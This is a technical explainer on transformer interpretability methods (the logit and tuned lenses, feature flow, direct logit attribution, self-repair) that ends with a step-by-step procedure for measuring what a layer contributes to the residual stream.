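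The layer equations don't guarantee that the lens will work, since rotations between layers would make its readings meaningless. nostalgebraist suggests two reasons why this doesn't happen. Skip connections make it easy for a layer to leave the coordinates unchanged, and weight decay favours many small changes over one large one. If the length of an update is proportional to the size of the layer's weights, ten updates of length 1/10 incur a tenth of the penalty of one update of length 1. Hewitt argues in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that the architecture alone doesn't show that the lens is valid, so researchers have to judge it by its results.

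Those results vary between models. In GPT-2, the input token almost never appears in the readings after the first layer, which is consistent with that layer's large change to the state's direction. However, the state still contains information about the input token. In a passage that repeats the words "when people say plasma", the lens ranked "plasma" low at the repetition until the last few layers, where the model correctly predicted it.

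*Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky et al., 2023) reports that in more than half of the layers of BLOOM and OPT-125M, the logit lens's top choice was often the input token itself. The skip path may explain this, because it keeps the input token's embedding e in the state. If a model uses the same matrix for embedding and scoring, e adds e·e to that token's own score before normalisation, which is usually more than it adds to any other token's score. The lens then shows the input token instead of the model's prediction for the next one. GPT-2 also uses one matrix for both purposes, so sharing the matrix isn't enough to cause the problem, and the layers' updates must also leave enough of the embedding in the state to affect the top choice.

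### The tuned lens

Belrose and colleagues traced the logit lens's errors to two causes. First, the lens leaves out the updates from later layers, which do not average zero, so every reading is shifted in the same direction. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between the lens's average predictions and the model's was 4 to 5 bits at most depths, where 0 would mean identical probabilities. The divergence between the average predictions of the smallest and largest Pythia models they compared, with 160 million and 12 billion parameters, was 0.0068 bits. Second, the directions in which states vary drift with depth, partly because a few very large coordinates appear at some layers and not at others.

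Their tuned lens corrects both errors with a matrix A and a vector b for each layer:

$$\text{TunedLens}_l(h) = \text{LogitLens}(A_l h + b_l)$$

Training starts with A as the identity matrix and adjusts A and b so that the readings match the model's final predictions as closely as possible. The model stays unchanged. On one passage, the tuned lens gave interpretable predictions for GPT-Neo-2.7B before layer 21, but the logit lens did not.

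The corrections are also evidence that neighbouring layers share coordinates. Belrose and colleagues found that in Pythia-12B, a correction trained for one layer usually worked at nearby layers with only a small increase in loss. The increase was larger between layers whose states varied in different directions (the rank correlation between the increase and the layers' similarity was −0.78). It was also larger when a correction trained on layers with the very large coordinates was used on layers without them than in the reverse case.

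A trained readout can pick up information that the model ignores. "Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens" tests for this by finding the directions whose removal most changes the lens's predictions, then removing the same directions from the model's states. At layer 18 of Pythia-410M, the effects on the lens and on the model's output had a rank correlation of 0.89, so the lens mostly relied on information the model used. But the model also responded to directions that hardly affected the lens.

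The series of readings can be useful in itself. Belrose and colleagues used tuned-lens predictions from all layers of Pythia-12B to detect prompt injections that told the model to give a wrong answer. Detection was perfect or nearly perfect on five of nine tasks. However, a baseline that used only the middle layer, but with its whole state rather than just predictions, did at least as well on eight of the nine.

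### Finding the layer that wrote a feature

If a probe works on the state after layer 20, an earlier layer may still have computed the property. Because the state is a sum, the probe's score before normalisation splits exactly into one term per layer:

$$w\cdot h_l = w\cdot h_0 + \sum_{j<l} w\cdot f_j$$

Suppose layer 5 adds 3.0 to the probe's score, layers 6 to 19 add 0.2 in total, layer 20 subtracts 0.1, and the embedding and other layers add nothing. The state after layer 20 then scores 3.1. The probe detects the property clearly there, although layer 5 contributed almost all of the score and layer 20 slightly reduced it. To find the source, researchers have to examine each layer's update or compare each state with the one before it.

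Laptev, Balagansky and colleagues (2025), in *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models*, did this for features from sparse autoencoders. They compared each feature of a layer's output state with the features of its input state, its attention output and its MLP output, and used the cosine between feature directions to find the closest match:

| Match in the input state | Match in the attention or MLP output | Likely origin |
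|---|---|---|
| Close | None | An earlier layer |
| Close | Close | An earlier layer, with changes in this one |
| None | Close | This layer |
| None | None | Unclear |

In Gemma 2 2B, the origins of many features in the first six layers were unclear. After layer 18, fewer new features appeared, and most features came from the previous state. Laptev and colleagues also removed the matched feature from the earlier state to see whether the later feature would disappear. For matches in the previous state, the later feature disappeared much more often when they removed the closest match than when they removed a random choice from the five closest. The similarity of two directions therefore indicates which earlier feature a later one depends on.

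### Features that persist and features that do not

Feature directions, like the states, change most at the start of the network. In *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for matches between the features of adjacent layers. In the smallest GPT-2, 86.8% of the features at layer 0 had no close match at layer 1, but only 16% of those at layer 1 had none at layer 2. From each later layer to the next, 60 to 70% of features persisted. In Gemma-2-2B, the share without a match fell from 82.8% to 51.9% and then to below 5%.

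These figures depend on a lenient definition of a match. Cho and colleagues required a cosine of only 0.3, which allows two directions to be 73 degrees apart. They also compared the 50 main directions of each layer's features. On a scale from 0 to 1, the alignment between adjacent later layers was above 0.9 in GPT-2 but averaged only about 0.5 in Gemma. The autoencoders' settings also affect matching. *Mechanistic Permutability* (2024) reports that matching features between layers becomes harder when more than 100 are active at once.

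Even if a direction persists, the feature may not stay active for a given token. Lawson, Farnik and colleagues (2024), in *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs*, trained a single sparse autoencoder on the states from all layers of a model, mainly using Pythia models. Over 10 million tokens, most features were active at several depths, but for any one token a feature was usually active at only one. The researchers had expected a feature to switch on at some depth and stay on, because the skip path preserves what a layer adds.

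A change of coordinates between layers doesn't seem to explain this, because the pattern was similar when Lawson and colleagues applied the tuned lens's corrections first. The autoencoder's design may contribute, because it kept only the 32 strongest features of each state. A feature could drop out because others had grown stronger, even if its vector was still in the stream. Even so, neighbouring states with a high cosine may not have the same active features. In larger Pythia models, neighbouring states were more similar and features stayed active across more layers.

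### How many recent layers a later layer needs

The effective layer horizon measures how far back a model's layers depend on earlier output. It is the smallest number k for which the model still works when each layer receives only the sum of the previous k layers' updates, instead of the full residual stream.

In GPT2-XL, the shortest horizon raises the loss from 3.14 to nearly 9. The loss falls smoothly as the horizon grows, most steeply between about 10 and 25 layers. Later layers therefore use much more than the last few updates. This fits the stream's growth of 4.5% per layer, which dilutes older updates only slowly. The smallest GPT-2 shows no clear horizon.

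The curve is hard to interpret because a horizon of k does not restrict the first k layers, which have no older updates to lose. Increasing k therefore exempts more layers, so the loss would fall even if every layer needed the whole stream. A fairer test of horizons up to 20 would restrict only layers 20 and above. The cut also removes the embedding and any large constants that early layers wrote, and normalisation then enlarges what remains. Some of the damage may come from these unfamiliar inputs rather than from missing information.

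### What attention maps leave out

Attention maps show how much weight each token gives to the others, but they omit the skip path. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, measured how much this omission matters. They split the output of each attention sublayer, including its skip connection and normalisation, into a part from other tokens and a part from the token itself. The mixing ratio compares the lengths of the two parts:

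$$\text{mixing ratio} = \frac{\lVert \text{part from other tokens}\rVert}{\lVert \text{part from other tokens}\rVert + \lVert \text{part from the token itself}\rVert}$$

They calculated it for BERT and the closely related RoBERTa on 992 passages from Wikipedia. The table compares it with simpler measures:

| What the measure includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights | 97% | 96% |
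| Lengths of the vectors that attention adds | 85% | 84% |
| Attention weights and a skip path of assumed equal weight | 49% | 48% |
| Lengths of the attention vectors and the actual skip path | 22% | 20% |
| The same, with normalisation | 19% | 16% |

Judging by attention weights alone, almost everything in a token's new state appears to come from other tokens. When the skip path and normalisation are included, less than a fifth does. Normalisation divides the token's own contribution and that of other tokens by the same number, which cannot change their ratio, so the further drop from including normalisation must come from subtracting the mean and from the learned factors.

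BERT and RoBERTa are post-norm models, but the skip path has a similar effect in pre-norm models. If an attention update comes entirely from other tokens and is r times as long as the state, the mixing ratio is r/(1 + r), or 9% for r = 0.1. Kobayashi and colleagues also found less mixing per layer in deeper models, from 37% in the tiny version of BERT to 15% in the large one.

The final state can contain a lot of context even when the ratio in each layer is low. If 81% of the state came from the token itself in each of BERT-base's 12 layers, only 8% of the final state would come from the original token. This calculation is rough because lengths don't measure information and the ratio leaves out the MLPs, so the true share could be quite different.

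### Splitting the scores between updates

The model's output scores can be split in the same way as a probe's. Let w_t be the scoring vector for token t, including the learned factors of the final RMSNorm, and let S be the number by which that normalisation divides the final state. Then

$$\text{score}_t = \frac{w_t\cdot h_0}{S} + \sum_{j=0}^{L-1}\frac{w_t\cdot f_j}{S}$$

Each term is the direct contribution of the embedding or of one layer, and each attention head can also have its own term. Researchers call this method direct logit attribution. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a textbook, justifies it by describing the final score as a linear function of the summed layer outputs. The score is linear only if S stays fixed, but S depends on every term in the sum.

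The split is exact for a single run of the model, but it doesn't predict what would happen without one of the updates. Suppose three updates make up the final state, the embedding adds nothing, and the final normalisation brings the state to length 1. The second coordinate is the score of token A:

| Update | Vector | Contribution to A's score | Contribution after deleting the first update |
|---|---|---|---|
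| First | (6, 1) | 0.10 | |
| Second | (0, 3) | 0.30 | 0.43 |
| Third | (0, 4) | 0.40 | 0.57 |
| Sum | (6, 8) | 0.80 | 1.00 |

The full state has length 10. Deleting the first update leaves (0, 7), which has length 7, so normalisation divides by 7 instead of 10 and enlarges the other two contributions. This raises A's score from 0.80 to 1.00, even though the deleted update contributed positively to that score.

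Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, derive this effect in general. If D is the change in the direct contribution, measured with the original S, and S′ is the new divisor, then

$$\text{change in score} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{score} + \frac{S}{S'}\,D$$

In the example, S/S′ is 10/7 and D is −0.1, which gives a change of 0.2. In a real model, the first term can matter even when S barely changes, because it is proportional to the whole score. If S/S′ is 1.02 and the score is 15, the first term adds 0.3.

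The error is large in practice. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* compared the split with the true direct effect of each attention head in the smallest GPT-2, which it measured by subtracting the head's output from the final state and normalising again. The split was off by 49% of the average effect. The error was zero in a version of the model whose normalisation divides by a fixed number.

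### When later updates change too

These calculations hold the other updates fixed, but in a running model, deleting an early update also changes the later ones. *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* makes the same point about adding a vector to the stream, which does not simply increase later states by that vector. Hewitt also notes that even in a network without skip connections, the final state is a weighted sum of the layers' outputs, with a weight of 1 on the last and 0 on the rest. We can therefore infer little about how a network will respond to a change from the fact that its final state is a sum.

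The split is especially misleading when layers cancel each other's outputs. Suppose an early head adds 1 to a token's score and a later layer subtracts 0.7 in response to that head's output. The split attributes 1 to the head, but deleting the head lowers the score by only 0.3 because the later layer no longer subtracts 0.7. *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) documents such a case in a four-layer model, where later heads consistently removed what earlier heads had written.

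Rushing and Nanda measured how often the rest of a model makes up for a missing attention head. They replaced the output of one head at a time with its output on unrelated text, using a million tokens for Pythia-1B. For many heads, the correct token's score fell by less than the head's direct contribution to it. The compensation varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the loss. On average, across many layers, changes in the final normalisation made up for about 30% of a head's direct contribution. Some of the remaining compensation came from a few MLP neurons that had been cancelling the head's output and did so less after it was replaced.

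The direct contribution describes how the model reached its score in the original run, while deletion shows how the rest of the model performs without the head, so neither number is the single correct measure of the head's importance.

### A procedure for measuring a layer

The following procedure separates what a layer receives from what it adds, and then tests whether the addition matters.

1. Record the state before and after each sublayer, and subtract to get the update. For each token, calculate r and c as well as the cosine between input and output. Average only afterwards, and report the median and the spread. In a post-norm model, take the difference before the sum is normalised, since the normalisation rescales the old state too.

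2. Compare the cosine with 1/√(1 + r²), the value for a perpendicular update of the same length. A layer with a cosine of 0.97 and an r of 0.25 matches this baseline. A layer with the same cosine and an r of 0.5 does not, because a perpendicular update of that length would give 0.89. Its c could be 0.73, in which case the update mostly lengthens the state. To judge whether c differs from chance, compare it with 1/√d and with the cosine between the state and another token's update.

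3. Repeat the calculation without the first token and other tokens with massive activations, and again after subtracting the average state. Report both sets of results.

4. Apply any probe, lens or feature search to the input state, the output state and the update separately. If a probe does equally well on the input and output states, the layer may have added nothing that the probe can detect. If it does well only on the output, calculate w·f to see how much the layer wrote along the probe's direction. Success on the update alone is not enough, because a layer that erases a feature also produces an update related to it.

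5. Change the update and run the rest of the model. Replacing it with its average or with an update from unrelated text is usually better than deleting it, because deletion changes the length of the stream more. In one head of Pythia-160M that Rushing and Nanda examined on the tokens where it contributed most, deletion shortened the final state every time, and replacement with output from unrelated text did so 91% of the time. Running the test both with S free to change and with S fixed at its original value separates the effect of normalisation from the response of later layers.

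The last step also needs a control, because changing almost anything in a network has some effect. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) linked features in adjacent layers by their estimated influence on each other, removed the earlier ones and measured how much the later ones weakened. In a standard vision transformer, removing the linked features weakened the later ones by 54.5%, averaged over different numbers of features. Removing randomly chosen features weakened them by 35.6%, so only the difference of about 19 points supports the proposed links. For a single layer's update, a suitable control is a random vector with the same r and c, which turns the state by the same angle but carries none of the layer's content.
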